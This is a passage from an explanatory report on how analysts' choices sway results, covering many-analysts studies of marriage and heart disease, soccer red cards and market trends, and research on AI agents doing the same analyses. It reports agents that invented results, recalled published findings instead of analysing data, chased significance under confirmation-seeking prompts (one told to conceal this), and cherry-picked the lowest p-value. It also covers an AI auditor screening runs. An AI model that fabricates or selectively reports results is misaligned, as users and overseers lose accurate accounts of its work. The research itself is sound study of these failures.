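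The difference in survival has to be large to account for the whole reversal. In this example, 46% of the never-married patients die, against 20% of the married. Kowall and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who lived alone or had never married fared worse after a heart attack or stroke, but they did not measure the difference in SHARE. Other causes, such as marriage after the illness, may contribute. A cross-sectional analysis counts someone who had a stroke at 40 and married at 45 as a married person with a stroke. Dates would settle such cases, but one group found that the age at marriage and the age at diagnosis were missing for about half of the people in its data.

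### Different methods or different questions

Analysts who disagree may be using different methods to estimate the same quantity, or they may be estimating different quantities. In the first situation at least one of them is wrong, apart from sampling error. In the second they can all be right. García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2026), in *Identification multiplicity across study designs*, separate the two with a short formula:

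ψⱼ − θ = (ψⱼ − θⱼ) + (θⱼ − θ)

Here θ is the effect the question is about, θⱼ is the effect analysis j is meant to estimate, and ψⱼ is the figure analysis j would produce with unlimited data. The bracket (ψⱼ − θⱼ) is the analysis's bias. The bracket (θⱼ − θ) is the difference between the effect the analysis is meant to estimate and the effect the question is about. An analyst cannot learn the size of each bracket from the data and has to work it out from the design.

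Kowall and colleagues distinguish the effect of the wedding itself from the cumulative effect of years of shared responsibilities and benefits. They also note that either effect could be estimated for everyone who could marry or only for those who have not yet had heart disease. They argue that the cross-sectional and longitudinal groups answered different research questions, so the 16 results are less contradictory than they look.

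Rohrer and colleagues agree that the target was uncertain but find this account incomplete, because Kowall and colleagues never spell out how the targets differ. They also point out that the survivor explanation concerns the assumptions needed to read an estimate as a causal effect. If those assumptions fail, 0.76 is a biased answer to the original question. García Meixide and Ríos Insua describe a third possibility. When a treatment affects who survives, a comparison among the survivors need not be a causal effect in any fixed population, because the treatment has partly determined who is in each group.

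The cross-sectional figure is most sensibly read as a good answer to the descriptive question of whether heart disease is more common among married or never-married older Europeans who are alive today. A health service planning its clinics might want to know that. But the organisers had asked about influence and incidence, and the figure is misleading as an answer to that question. Kowall and colleagues come close to saying so when they write that longitudinal analyses should be preferred. It would also be a mistake to treat the gap between 0.76 and 1.10 as a nonstandard error and widen everyone's confidence interval to cover it. The midpoint on the logarithmic scale, 0.91, describes neither the living population nor the risk of falling ill.

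The small differences between adjustment sets are harder to interpret. Rohrer and colleagues find them surprising, because leaving out confounders and including unsuitable covariates should both bias the result. They offer an optimistic explanation, that there is little confounding between marriage and heart disease, and a pessimistic one, that there is so much confounding that even the 11-variable set barely reduces it, perhaps because the survey measures the covariates badly. They add that the difference between 1.10 and 1.16 might matter, and that it looks small here only compared with the sampling error and the gap between cross-sectional and longitudinal results.

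We can't tell from the estimates which of these explanations is right, because every adjustment set could lack the same confounder, as could the red meat models. García Meixide and Ríos Insua make the general point that comparing analyses can reveal biases that differ between them, but never a bias they all share. The range of 1.10 to 1.16 slightly favours the hopeful view for the covariates that SHARE measures well, because it includes the estimate with no adjustment, even for age, which surveys record accurately and which strongly affects heart disease. This result is not evidence about confounders that SHARE did not record.

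The pattern in the tests fits what the organisers had and had not specified. They had specified the marital groups and the disease, and Rohrer and colleagues remark that the exact coding of these barely affected the size of the estimates. They had indicated the time frame only through the word "incidence", and six of the 16 groups did not follow it. Rohrer and colleagues think that only a much more explicit question would remove such ambiguity. It could describe what would happen to the same people under each marital status, or set out a hypothetical trial for the analysis to imitate.

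### A hundred published claims

This was one question about one dataset, so it can't show how often experts disagree in general. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) gives a better idea. It covers 100 studies from a stratified random sample of articles published between 2009 and 2018. For each study, the organisers picked one claim and gave the original data to at least five analysts, who worked alone. In all, 457 analysts produced 504 reanalyses.

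Each analyst had two tasks. In Task 1, they could run as many analyses as they liked but had to reach a single conclusion about whether the data supported the claim. In Task 2, they had to produce one statistical result, following instructions (on exclusions, for example) meant to make it comparable with a specific result in the original article.

Both tasks produced a figure of 34%, and the two are easy to confuse. For 34 of the 100 claims, every analyst in Task 1 reached the original conclusion. In Task 2, 34% of the effect sizes that the organisers could convert to a common scale, Cohen's d, came within 0.05 of the original. Cohen's d expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and 0.05 is a strict tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.20, the share rose to 57%.

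There was less disagreement among the individual verdicts. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. If each reanalysis had independently had a 74% chance of reaching the original conclusion, all five analysts would have reached it for about 22% of the claims. The actual figure was 34%, so the disagreement was concentrated in some of the claims.

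Claims from observational studies were less robust than claims from experiments. Reanalyses fully agreed on nearly half of the experimental claims but fewer than a third of the observational ones, and individual reanalyses of experiments reached the original conclusion 13 percentage points more often. Aczel and colleagues suggest that controlled conditions and fewer variables leave analysts with fewer choices. Their comparison is exploratory and they did not test it for significance, but the explanation is plausible because randomisation removes the need to choose which variables to adjust for to deal with confounding. Analysts who rated their own statistical expertise highly departed from the original results about as often as other analysts.

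The organisers dropped articles whose results they could not reproduce with the original method, and they let the analysts read the original article, both of which favour agreement. But every claim rested on a result that the original authors had published as significant, which favours disagreement. The average effect was 0.73 in the original articles and 0.49 in the reanalyses (medians 0.43 and 0.35). The original authors may have chosen analyses that gave larger effects, or the new analysts may have leaned towards smaller ones. In the Max Planck Society's *Analytical method has impact on the findings*, Aczel says that the results "do not call into question the credibility of earlier research". The drop in effect sizes is a reason for some doubt about that. It also means that some of the 24% may reflect selective reporting by the original authors. The marriage study had largely removed the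 motive for such reporting.

The study can't show either whether results differed because teams used different methods or because they tried to estimate different things. Aczel and colleagues say vague hypotheses are a plausible source of disagreement, but that they could not test this in a controlled way. The smaller marriage study is more informative on this question because its organisers went back to the data and changed one thing at a time.

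### The target an agent inherits

An AI research agent given the marriage question and the SHARE files would also have to choose a time frame, and that choice can reverse the answer. This supports the premise that questions leave open choices that matter, but it doesn't show how often agents would go wrong. Kowall and colleagues suspect that some groups avoided a longitudinal analysis because SHARE is complicated and they wanted to finish in a limited time. Linking six waves of interviews takes an agent much less effort, so we can't use the human split of ten to six to predict what agents would do.

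Language models often miss an unstated target, though the direct evidence for this comes from prediction rather than effect estimation. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for predicting risk. In one task, a child-welfare hotline must decide which reports to investigate, so it needs to know how likely a child is to be referred again if nobody steps in. Past records include children whose families received help, which may have lowered their risk. Code that learns from all the records therefore predicts risk under past decisions instead of the risk if nobody steps in. As in the marriage study, the recorded outcomes depend on something that happened to people earlier.

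Zhang and Coston tested the five newest models in September 2026. When the prompt gave no hint of how the intervention affects outcomes or how staff would use the predictions, the models wrote code for the intended target in 23% of responses on child welfare, 2% on health care and 78% on job training. When the prompt explained both in plain language, the share rose to at least 99% in all three settings. The models could do the right analysis but often did not work out that it was needed.

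Runs of the same model can also make different choices. Given the same child-welfare prompt 30 times, Claude Opus 5.5 hit the intended target 24 times and Claude Fable 5.1 seven times, so someone who asked either model twice could easily get code for two different quantities. On the health-care prompt, the models nearly always missed the target, so a user who reran it to check the result would have found close agreement on the wrong quantity. These were single responses, and nobody ran the code. An agent that explores the data might notice more.

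The responses disclosed part of the problem. In 86 of the 150 child-welfare responses, the newest models mentioned that interventions affect outcomes but did not correct for this, and 63 of those 86 stated that the code did not estimate risk without intervention.

*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) found less disclosure by agents that do run their own code. In each of 51 prediction tasks, the researchers gave the column to be predicted an uninformative name and added a decoy column with the same distribution of values. Five agents, built on since-replaced models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, predicted the wrong column in 39% to 63% of the tasks and never flagged the ambiguity. The failure to flag it is more serious than the error rate, since choosing at random between two equally plausible columns would be wrong half the time. Letting the agents ask one clarifying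 question recovered much of the lost performance, but they could not reliably tell when they needed to ask.

A human supervisor can't be relied on to catch a wrong target. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 practitioners of causal inference analyse data with an AI agent. For each of four analytic decisions, a coin toss determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The practitioners went along with the agent 86% of the time. They might have resisted more if the agent had argued for something plainly wrong, but six of the 16 expert groups did not see a cross-sectional analysis of marriage and heart disease as plainly wrong.

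## Red cards, coding speed and television news: agents given a fixed quantity to estimate

Sixteen groups of experts interpreted one question about marriage in different ways, and those differences alone could reverse the answer. Critics make a similar complaint about the best-known many-analysts study, which asked about red cards in soccer. AI agents have since repeated that study, but were told which quantity to report.

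### Twenty-nine teams

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. A red card sends a player off for the rest of the match. The data covered 2,053 men who played in the top divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain in 2012–13. Each of the 146,028 rows described one player and one referee he had met during his career. Two raters had scored the players' skin tone from photographs.

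The teams reported odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found that darker-skinned players received significantly more red cards, and nine found no significant difference. The teams used 21 different sets of covariates.

The range makes the estimates look more scattered than they were. The middle half of them lay between 1.21 and 1.39, and the two highest, 2.88 and 2.93, had confidence intervals reaching 11 and 79. Much of the split over significance came from how teams calculated their standard errors. Two teams got an odds ratio of 1.21, but one gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.20 to 1.21 and the other 0.97 to 1.46. The team with the narrow interval had treated every row as separate evidence. But a player has a row for each referee he met, and his skin tone is the same in all of them, so 100 rows about one player give much less information about skin tone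 than 100 rows about 100 players. The other team used clustered standard errors, which allow for related rows.

Silberzahn and colleagues did not find that differences among the analysts explained the variation in their estimates. The correlation between a team leader's initial belief about the hypothesis and the team's estimate was 0.14, with a confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.49. More expert teams disagreed among themselves about as much as less expert ones. Analyses that other teams rated highly had a median odds ratio of 1.31, compared with 1.28 for the rest.

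The 29 results were not fully independent either. Teams commented on one another's methods before submitting their final analyses, which should have made their results more similar. In a later discussion, one analyst noticed that adjusting for a player's club and league might explain some of the non-significant results. The data listed each player's club at the time the organisers obtained them, not when he received the card. The organisers asked the ten teams that had used these covariates to rerun their models without them, and let the teams revise their final answers.

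### Four readings of one question

Two sociologists at LMU Munich reanalysed the data in 2021 and blamed the wording of the question. They found at least four interpretations of it in the teams' reports, each of which calls for different covariates. Some teams measured the plain difference in red cards between darker and lighter players. Most tried to isolate discrimination, which meant adjusting for things like playing position that could produce a difference without any bias. Others looked for the best predictors of red cards or explored unusual methods.

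The sociologists then chose discrimination as the question and ran 486 models that they considered reasonable for it. The median odds ratio was 1.28 and the standard deviation was 0.06, compared with 0.45 among the 29 teams. Without the two extreme estimates, the teams' standard deviation falls to about 0.18, but the standard deviation across the 486 models is still two thirds smaller.

The disagreement over significance did not shrink. Of the 486 models, 68% gave a significant result, almost exactly the share of teams that had found one. The estimates had moved closer together, but were so near the significance threshold that small differences between models still determined whether a result was significant. A clearer question can therefore narrow the range of estimates without increasing agreement about significance.

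The ten teams that the sociologists were sure had been studying discrimination are a better guide to how analysts behave than these 486 models. The standard deviation of the ten teams' estimates was 0.10.

### Three tasks with the quantity stated

Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the soccer data and two other datasets, and told them what to report for each.

| Task | Quantity to report | Choices that differed between runs |
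|---|---|---|
| Red cards | difference in the chance of a red card between dark- and light-skinned players, after adjustment | linear or logistic model; clustering of standard errors; handling of rare events |
| Coding speed | ratio of average task times with and without AI help, comparing each developer's tasks with one another | covariates; complexity of the model; removal of outliers |
| Television news | change in ideological mismatch for each extra standard deviation of news watching | number of covariates; regression method; standard errors; which survey years to pool |

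The coding data came from a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The hypothesis was that AI help makes programmers slower. The television data came from the American National Election Studies, a series of voter surveys that began in 1948. The hypothesis was that people who watch more news choose an ideological label that more closely matches the policies they support. "Mismatch" is the gap between the label and the policies, so a negative number would support the hypothesis.

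Telling agents which quantity to estimate makes their results comparable. If light-skinned players received a red card in four of every 1,000 games, an odds ratio of 1.31 would mean about 1.2 extra red cards per 1,000 games for dark-skinned players, or 0.12 percentage points. Two agents that had found the same thing might seem to disagree if one reported the odds ratio and the other reported the difference.

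However, the instructions did not fully specify the quantity to estimate. "After adjustment" leaves open what to adjust for, which is also where readings of the red-card question had differed. In the television task, an agent that weights respondents to match the American population describes a different group from one that doesn't, and agents that pool different survey years average over different periods. Under a strict definition, these are different estimands. Bertran and colleagues ruled out disagreement over which statistic to report, but some of the remaining spread may come from agents estimating slightly different quantities.

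Even the significance test was ambiguous. The task descriptions specified a one-sided p-value, but the instructions for checking the reports referred to a two-sided one. A result in the predicted direction with a two-sided p-value of 0.08 has a one-sided p-value of 0.04, so it is significant at the 5% level only on the one-sided test.

Four models took part: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. All four now have successors. Each agent worked with its Python session, command line and file editor until it was ready to report, then had to declare the hypothesis supported or not supported. Inconclusive evidence counted as not supported. Under the neutral instructions, the agent was an expert statistician and had to document every exclusion, covariate and transformation. In four other versions, Bertran and colleagues used persona prompts to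 change the agent's attitude to the hypothesis. They collected 4,946 runs in all.

### What the auditor threw out

In pilot runs, some agents wrote confident reports full of invented results. Others recalled the published soccer findings from their training data and never analysed the file. Bertran and colleagues therefore had another AI model audit every run. The auditor read the whole transcript, including commands, code and intermediate output, so it could check whether the numbers in the report came from the agent's own calculations. It scored each run on 13 aspects, such as whether the agent had estimated the right quantity and whether the standard errors suited the study design.

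The screening removed runs that invented output, estimated the wrong quantity or gave no measure of uncertainty. In the March 2026 version of the study, 3,303 runs passed and 33% failed. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a paper on mapping agents' choices, gives a pass rate of 86% for the same project, presumably from a later version.

The overall failure rate is a poor guide to ordinary use because it includes runs whose prompts pushed the agent towards a result. The table shows the percentage of runs that failed under the neutral prompt and under two prompts with instructions to seek confirmation.

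| Model | Neutral | Confirmation-seeking | Strongly confirmation-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 41% | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 39% | 32% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19% | 33% | 57% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 29% | 82% | 84% |
| All four | 23% | 53% | 57% |

The auditor was also Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model with the lowest failure rate. It rejected nearly half of the Sonnet runs under the strongest prompt, so it was not simply lenient towards its own work. But a model may overlook mistakes in another run that it would make itself, and the 5% could partly reflect that. An auditor from another company would have been a useful check. Bertran and colleagues leave open how to evaluate such a judge.

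A run with invented numbers is an error, not an instance of analytic flexibility, so it makes sense to study the spread among the runs that passed the audit. Someone who uses an agent without an auditor would be exposed to both the invented numbers and the spread.

### How much agents disagree without a push

Among the runs that passed, the estimates for television news ranged from negative to positive. Agents disagreed on whether heavy viewers' labels fitted their policies better or worse. Bertran and colleagues report similar dispersion for red cards and coding speed, and say that independent runs often reached opposite verdicts on the hypothesis.

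These results support the premise that agents' choices differ between runs, but they don't show how much variation an ordinary user would see. Each curve of estimates combines runs from four models and five prompts. Bertran and colleagues chart the curves without printing their end points, and give no numerical range for the neutral prompt alone. That range can't be wider than the full one, and might be much narrower. Part of the spread also comes from the choice of model. With the same prompt, the four models could differ substantially in how often they supported the hypothesis about red cards or coding speed, though they differed less on television news.

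*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) gives better figures on how one model varies when it analyses the soccer data. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex answered the red-card question 100 times on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes), and 86% of its answers were above 50. Three data scientists scored the 29 human reports on the same scale, and 76% were above 50. Two of the agent's runs picked at random would therefore give opposite answers about 24% of the time, compared with about 38% for two of the human reports. The agent's answers also formed two tight clusters, around 70 and around 40, while the human scores were spread more evenly.

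The agent was more consistent than the human teams, but about one run in seven still gave the opposite answer. That figure reflects more than chance, because Rewolinski and colleagues also varied the input in ways that should not sway an experienced analyst. They added irrelevant columns, disguised or scrambled the column names, or opened the question with a strong opinion. Scrambled names in particular could explain some of the answers below 50.

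They also compared a different agent system's choices of main variable, control variables, model and conclusion across runs. The main variable changed least, presumably because the question usually dictates it. The controls and the model varied more, and the conclusion varied most, since the agent had to weigh conflicting evidence and commit to a judgement. Two runs can apparently produce much the same regression table and still disagree about what it means, even when the estimand is fixed.

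An agent's own certainty is little help to a reader. Rewolinski and colleagues had a second agent read each analysis and guess how many of 100 reruns would give a more positive answer. The correlation between these guesses and the other runs' results was 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on data in which they had shuffled every column to destroy any relationship.

### Remembering the answer

The soccer study is famous, and a model trained on accounts of it might reproduce its conclusion or its methods. The agents' estimates would be too similar if they all repeated the conclusion, and might be too spread out if the agents imitated the variety of the 29 teams' statistical models.

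The shuffled data offer a partial test of whether the agent was reciting the published finding. If it was, it would say yes even when the columns were no longer related. Rewolinski and colleagues compared the answers on real and shuffled data with an overlap coefficient, which is 0 for distributions with no overlap and 1 for identical ones. For soccer it was below 0.2, so GPT-5.2-Codex was evidently responding to the data, although memory could still have influenced which covariates it chose or how it read a borderline result.

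Bertran and colleagues addressed the same worry with their choice of tasks. The METR trial was probably too recent to appear in the models' training data, and they reversed the direction of its original hypothesis. They considered the television task the least contaminated of the three. Its estimates still fell on both sides of zero, so recall of a famous controversy can't fully explain why agents disagree.

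### The same prompt ten times

Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, tested how much results vary at sampling temperatures below the 1.0 that Bertran and colleagues had used. They used six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, four temperatures from 0 to 1, and two ways of giving the instructions. They ran each of the 48 combinations ten times, for 480 attempts. GPT-5-mini accepts only its default temperature, so there were 42 distinct combinations.

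The task was more tightly specified than the ones Bertran and colleagues had set. The data covered 3,718 public appointments in New Brunswick, Canada, split into 12 yearly files. The model had to combine the files, mark an appointment as a reappointment if the person had held the same post in the same organisation before, and calculate each organisation's yearly reappointment rate. It then had to regress that rate on the number of appointments. The prompt specified the regression and left no covariates to choose.

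Runs with identical settings still gave different results, even at a temperature of zero, where tiny rounding differences can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. The estimated slopes varied in size and sign. They fell into clusters, which suggests that the models were analyzing the data in a few distinct ways.

Cui and Alexander traced the differences mainly to data preparation. About 1.5% of the records, or some 56 appointments, name no organisation. A script can drop them or treat the blank as a separate organisation, and the choice changes which observations enter the regression. Scripts also sorted tied records differently, which changed who counted as having held a post before. Few reports would mention a sorting rule, and readers would be unlikely to ask about it.

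As with red meat, the sign of the estimate varied between attempts, but most attempts found no significant relationship. When the model wrote a separate script for each step, no attempt gave a t-statistic (the slope divided by its standard error) above 2 in absolute value, roughly the threshold for significance. When it wrote one script for the whole task, a few did.

The models in this experiment wrote their code in one go, without seeing any output. This tests randomness more cleanly than a full agent run, because intermediate results couldn't change a model's approach. But it may be a poor guide to how much agents vary. An agent that checks intermediate results can correct a mistake and return to the common approach, or it can pursue a chance finding and move further from that approach.

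The results weaken the objection that Bertran and colleagues created the diversity in their results artificially by choosing a temperature of 1.0. A lower temperature might well have reduced the diversity, but it would not have guaranteed identical analyses. Users also can't always choose the temperature. GPT-5-mini's was fixed, and GPT-5.2 accepted a custom one only with its built-in reasoning switched off, which few people would want for a serious analysis.

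### What a prompt can do

Bertran and colleagues changed the prompt but kept the data, the hypothesis and the quantity to be estimated the same. In one persona prompt they gave the agent the expectation that the hypothesis was probably false, and in another that it was true, but in both they still asked for a sound analysis. In the two confirmation-seeking prompts, they told the agent to search for the defensible analysis that most favoured the hypothesis. In the stronger of these, they made this the main goal and told the agent to leave the instruction out of its report.

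The share of runs that supported the hypothesis rose by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 for coding speed between the sceptical prompt and the strongest confirmation-seeking one. Red cards fell in between. The order of the prompts was the same for all four models. The large shifts came from asking the agent for a result, while calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference. Similarly, the human teams' initial beliefs had barely predicted their estimates.

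The biggest gap appeared in the randomised trial, even though experiments had held up much better in the reanalyses by Aczel and colleagues. Even with randomised data, an analyst still has to decide what to do with a task that took ten times as long as the others. Agents under the strongest prompt removed statistical outliers much more often, and if a few slow tasks are obscuring a difference, dropping them can reveal it. Bertran and colleagues think the size of the gap also reflects how strong each effect was. When the evidence is borderline, a small change in the analysis can change the conclusion.

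In the other tasks, the strongest prompt also influenced ordinary decisions. Agents analysing television news favoured simpler regressions without survey weights, which tend to give narrower confidence intervals. Sceptical agents analysing red cards often clustered their standard errors by player, the same choice that had separated the two human teams with an odds ratio of 1.21. Agents under the strongest prompt used less cautious methods. Bertran and colleagues identified such decisions with a fixed but incomplete list for each dataset. *ForkSCOPE* reports that about a third of 1,120 recovered choices did not fit the lists, and that in one example a missing choice changed the conclusion.

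The auditor removed more than half of the confirmation-seeking runs, but the differences between prompts persisted among the runs that passed. This comparison may be biased because the prompt affected which runs passed as well as what they found. Comparing all runs avoids this problem but includes the invented results. Both comparisons show an effect in the same direction, so there is little doubt that it exists, although the gap between prompts was larger before screening.

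However, someone can also get a convenient answer without a loaded prompt, by rerunning the agent. If 14% of an agent's runs on the red-card question come out below 50, someone who wants a "no" and runs the agent ten times has a 78% chance of getting at least one. The agent can also choose among results within a single run. On the shuffled data, Rewolinski and colleagues sometimes saw their agent try several tests and base its answer on the one with the lowest p-value, though nobody had asked for a positive finding.

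Researchers choose which runs to discard and how to word a prompt, and even a careful report on methods may omit these choices. The agent's code doesn't contain them either, so comparing the code with the report line by line won't reveal the omissions. Bertran and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish their full prompts along with the code and data, and to show the results of many runs instead of one.

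## Financial market trends: 164 human teams and two sets of AI agents

Runs of one AI model share the same training, so they may vary less than human analysts do. Testing this requires a large human sample for comparison. Menkveld and colleagues collected one in finance by having 164 research teams test the same six hypotheses on the same trading data. Two groups of researchers have since given AI agents similar tasks.

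### The human baseline

The teams received 720 million records of trades from 2002 to 2018 in EURO STOXX 50 futures, contracts whose value follows an index of large euro-area companies. Each hypothesis concerned a trend, such as whether the market had become more efficient or whether clients' share of trading volume had changed. For each one, teams chose their own measure and estimated its average yearly percentage change. Everyone who completed the project became a co-author regardless of what they found, so they had little reason to search for significant results.

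The teams' median estimate for market efficiency was a fall of 1.1% a year, with an interquartile range of 6.7 percentage points. The median standard error of 2.5 points corresponds to an interquartile range of about 3.4 points, so the estimates were about twice as spread out as sampling error alone would make them. Overall, Menkveld and colleagues judge variation across teams and sampling error to be similar in size. Even for clients' share of volume, which analysts can calculate almost directly from the records, the estimates had an interquartile range of 1.2 points around a median of −3.3%.

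The teams then revised their work in three stages. They received comments from two reviewers, saw the five papers that reviewers had rated highest, and finally gave an estimate that they no longer had to back with code. The interquartile range fell by 47% over the whole process, although no single step had a statistically significant effect. Teams could adopt other people's results in the last two stages, so some of the convergence may be copying.

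### 150 agents and one American fund

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave a similar assignment to 150 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One hundred ran on the model Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Opus 4.6. Newer versions have since replaced both models. The data covered every trade and quote from 2015 to 2024 in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of American shares. Each agent explored the data, wrote and ran code, and wrote a report of 2,000 to 4,000 words. Gao and Xiao kept the agents in separate containers because, in a trial run without containers, agents could look at one another's output.

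| Trend | Middle half of the estimates (% a year) | Main source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.7 to 1.7 | choice of measure, and how to apply it |
| Quoted spread | −6.6 to −6.2 | straight-line or logarithmic trend |
| Realised spread | 2.3 to 7.6 | how much weight large trades get |
| Trading volume | −4.6 to 6.1 | dollars or shares |
| Volatility within the day | 3.0 to 3.5 | straight-line or logarithmic trend |
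| Price impact of trades | −13.2 to −2.9 | choice of measure |

The agents were asked only whether daily trading volume had changed. Ninety of them multiplied shares by price and found that dollar volume grew by about 6.1% a year, while the other 60 counted shares and found that volume fell by about 4.6% a year. Agents within each group hardly differed, with interquartile ranges of 0.25 and 0.11 points. The gap of nearly 11 points between the groups reflects the rise in SPY's price over the decade. Both answers are correct for the measure used, but a client who asked one agent would have received only one of them.

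The instructions defined the quoted spread as the difference between the lowest price at which someone offers to sell and the highest price at which someone offers to buy. All 150 agents found that it had narrowed, and the interquartile range of their estimates was 0.43 points. Most of this small variation came from how the agents estimated the trend, and those who used the same method agreed almost exactly. Some fitted a straight line, whose slope Gao and Xiao later converted into a percentage of the average spread, while others fitted a trend to the logarithm of the spread.

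Gao and Xiao conclude that disagreement comes mainly from abstract wording, and the volume example supports this. But whether the instructions defined a measure did not always predict whether the agents agreed on it. Gao and Xiao defined the realised spread, which compares the price of a trade with the market price some time later, but did not specify whether larger trades should count for more, and the estimates varied widely. They gave no formula for volatility, yet the agents agreed closely.

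The interquartile range can also hide a split. Opus agents chose dollar volume 80% of the time, so both ends of their interquartile range would lie among the dollar-volume results, and the range would look small. Yet one Opus agent in five reported the opposite trend, and two Opus agents picked at random would contradict each other about a third of the time. Sonnet agents split evenly, so two of them would contradict each other about half the time. Runs of a single model therefore did choose differently on this question, and mixing the two models explains little of the spread.

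### The styles of two models

On market efficiency, the choice of AI model mattered much more. In an efficient market, prices should follow a random walk, in which past price changes don't help predict the next one. An analyst can check this by computing the autocorrelation, which is the correlation between one price change and the next and equals zero for a random walk. The alternative is the variance ratio, which divides the variance of price changes over a longer interval by the variance expected from shorter ones and equals 1 for a random walk. All 50 Opus agents chose the variance ratio, whereas 87% of the Sonnet agents chose autocorrelation.

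The variance ratio and the autocorrelation are closely related. When the longer interval is twice the shorter one, the variance ratio is 1 plus the autocorrelation. But the same change can be a very different percentage of each measure. If the autocorrelation moves from −0.10 to −0.05, it halves in size, while the variance ratio rises from 0.90 to 0.95, an increase of less than 6%. Some agents therefore analysed how far the variance ratio was from 1, and some of these kept the sign of the difference while others dropped it.

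Gao and Xiao call such stable preferences "empirical styles". The two models differed on several other choices too:

- For the quoted spread, 86% of Opus agents used a logarithmic trend, compared with 10% of Sonnet agents.
- For the realised spread, 79% of Sonnet agents gave every trade the same weight, compared with 18% of Opus agents.
- Monthly instead of daily data appealed to 28% of Opus agents and 6% of Sonnet agents.

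Someone who picks a model also picks its style, usually without knowing it. An Opus agent cost about 1.6 times as much as a Sonnet agent in this experiment, so a researcher might choose Sonnet to save money and get autocorrelation. Because the agents had to name and explain their measures, a reader of an Opus agent's report would learn that it used a variance ratio, but not that a different model would almost certainly have used something else. Rerunning Opus would not reveal this either, because all 50 runs made the same choice. However, the comparison covers only two models from one company, both run in the same software.

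### Review and imitation

Gao and Xiao then put the agents through two rounds of feedback modelled on the human study. First, a Sonnet reviewer and an Opus reviewer scored each report and wrote comments, and the agent revised its work. Next, every agent saw the five highest-scoring reports and could revise again. The table shows the interquartile range at each stage, in percentage points a year.

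| Trend | Working alone | After AI review | After seeing the top five reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | 2.69 | 5.68 |
| Quoted spread | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Realised spread | 5.28 | 5.56 | 3.01 |
| Trading volume | 10.69 | 10.69 | 10.69 |
| Volatility | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Price impact | 10.34 | 10.44 | 2.09 |

The spread of the agents' estimates barely changed after the written reviews, even though the agents acted on them. After review, 42% changed the name of a measure and 44% moved an estimate by more than half a point. But each agent received different comments, and about as many estimates moved away from the median as towards it. Gao and Xiao contrast this with the human teams, whose estimates converged gradually. However, the human study could not establish that the reviews on their own had reduced the spread, which makes the contrast weaker than it looks.

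The top reports had a much larger effect. The spread of estimates fell by 98% for the quoted spread and 80% for price impact. It also fell by 97% among agents measuring dollar volume and 99% among those measuring share volume, although the membership of these two groups had mostly changed by then.

For price impact, four of the five top reports measured how far individual trades moved the price. The fifth used the Amihud ratio, which divides the size of a price change by the dollar volume traded. After seeing these reports, 58 of the 60 agents that had used the Amihud ratio dropped it, and the share of agents using the majority's measure rose from 56% to 99%, even though they had learned nothing new about the market. A reader who saw only the final reports would find almost 150 agents using the same measure, with no sign that many of them had first chosen a different one.

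The volume results are stranger, because agents switched measures in both directions after reading the same five top reports. Two of those reports used share volume, two used dollar volume and one counted trades. Seventy-eight of the 90 dollar-volume agents switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 share-volume agents switched to dollars. Another 17 agents began counting trades, and only 14 of the 150 kept their original measure. The interquartile range was exactly the same afterward as before. Gao and Xiao call the switching "imitation without understanding", and it is hard to see another explanation.

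Agreement counts as evidence when analysts reach it separately, because they are then unlikely to have all made the same accidental mistake. When everyone copies five reports, 150 matching results contain about as much independent information as those five, and any flaw the five share is copied too. AI reviewers had also selected the five, and on volume they tended to give higher marks to the measure that most agents already used. Gao and Xiao did not test whether the reviewers favoured their own model's style. They say that the final estimates are more alike than the first ones but no more correct.

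Imitation could also create new disagreement. After seeing the top reports on market efficiency, 62 of the 87 agents using autocorrelation switched to the variance ratio. Among them, agents that used the ratio's signed difference from 1 found growth of about 5.5% a year, while those that used the absolute difference found almost no trend.

On volatility, the top reports gave 2020 and 2022 their own terms in the regression so that conditions in those two years could not distort the estimated trend. Only 1% of agents had made this adjustment when working alone, but 96% did so afterwards. The typical estimate fell from growth of about 3.1% a year to about 0.2% for agents using a straight-line trend and 1.2% for those using a logarithmic one.

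Before the agents saw those reports, half of them had estimates between 3.0% and 3.5%. These estimates depended on treating 2020 and 2022 as ordinary years, and changing that one choice moved the estimate by several times the original interquartile range. Whether the two years belong in the trend depends on what the user wants to know, but a user who reran the agent would almost never have noticed the choice and would have concluded that the result was solid.

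### GPT-5.2 and the original task

Gao and Xiao had no human results for their questions about SPY, so they could not measure whether their agents varied more or less than people would. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI "Errors"*, could make this comparison because they used the original futures data. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which now has a successor, 158 times with the same instructions as the 164 human teams.

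A confidentiality agreement prevented the researchers from giving the data to GPT-5.2, so the model read a description of the files and a few sample rows, then wrote a complete program. The researchers' computer ran the program and returned any error messages, and the model had up to eight attempts to fix it.

The table compares the interquartile ranges of the estimates that humans and AI runs reported, in percentage points a year.

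| Trend | Human teams | GPT-5.2 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| Realised spread | 7.5 | 8.4 |
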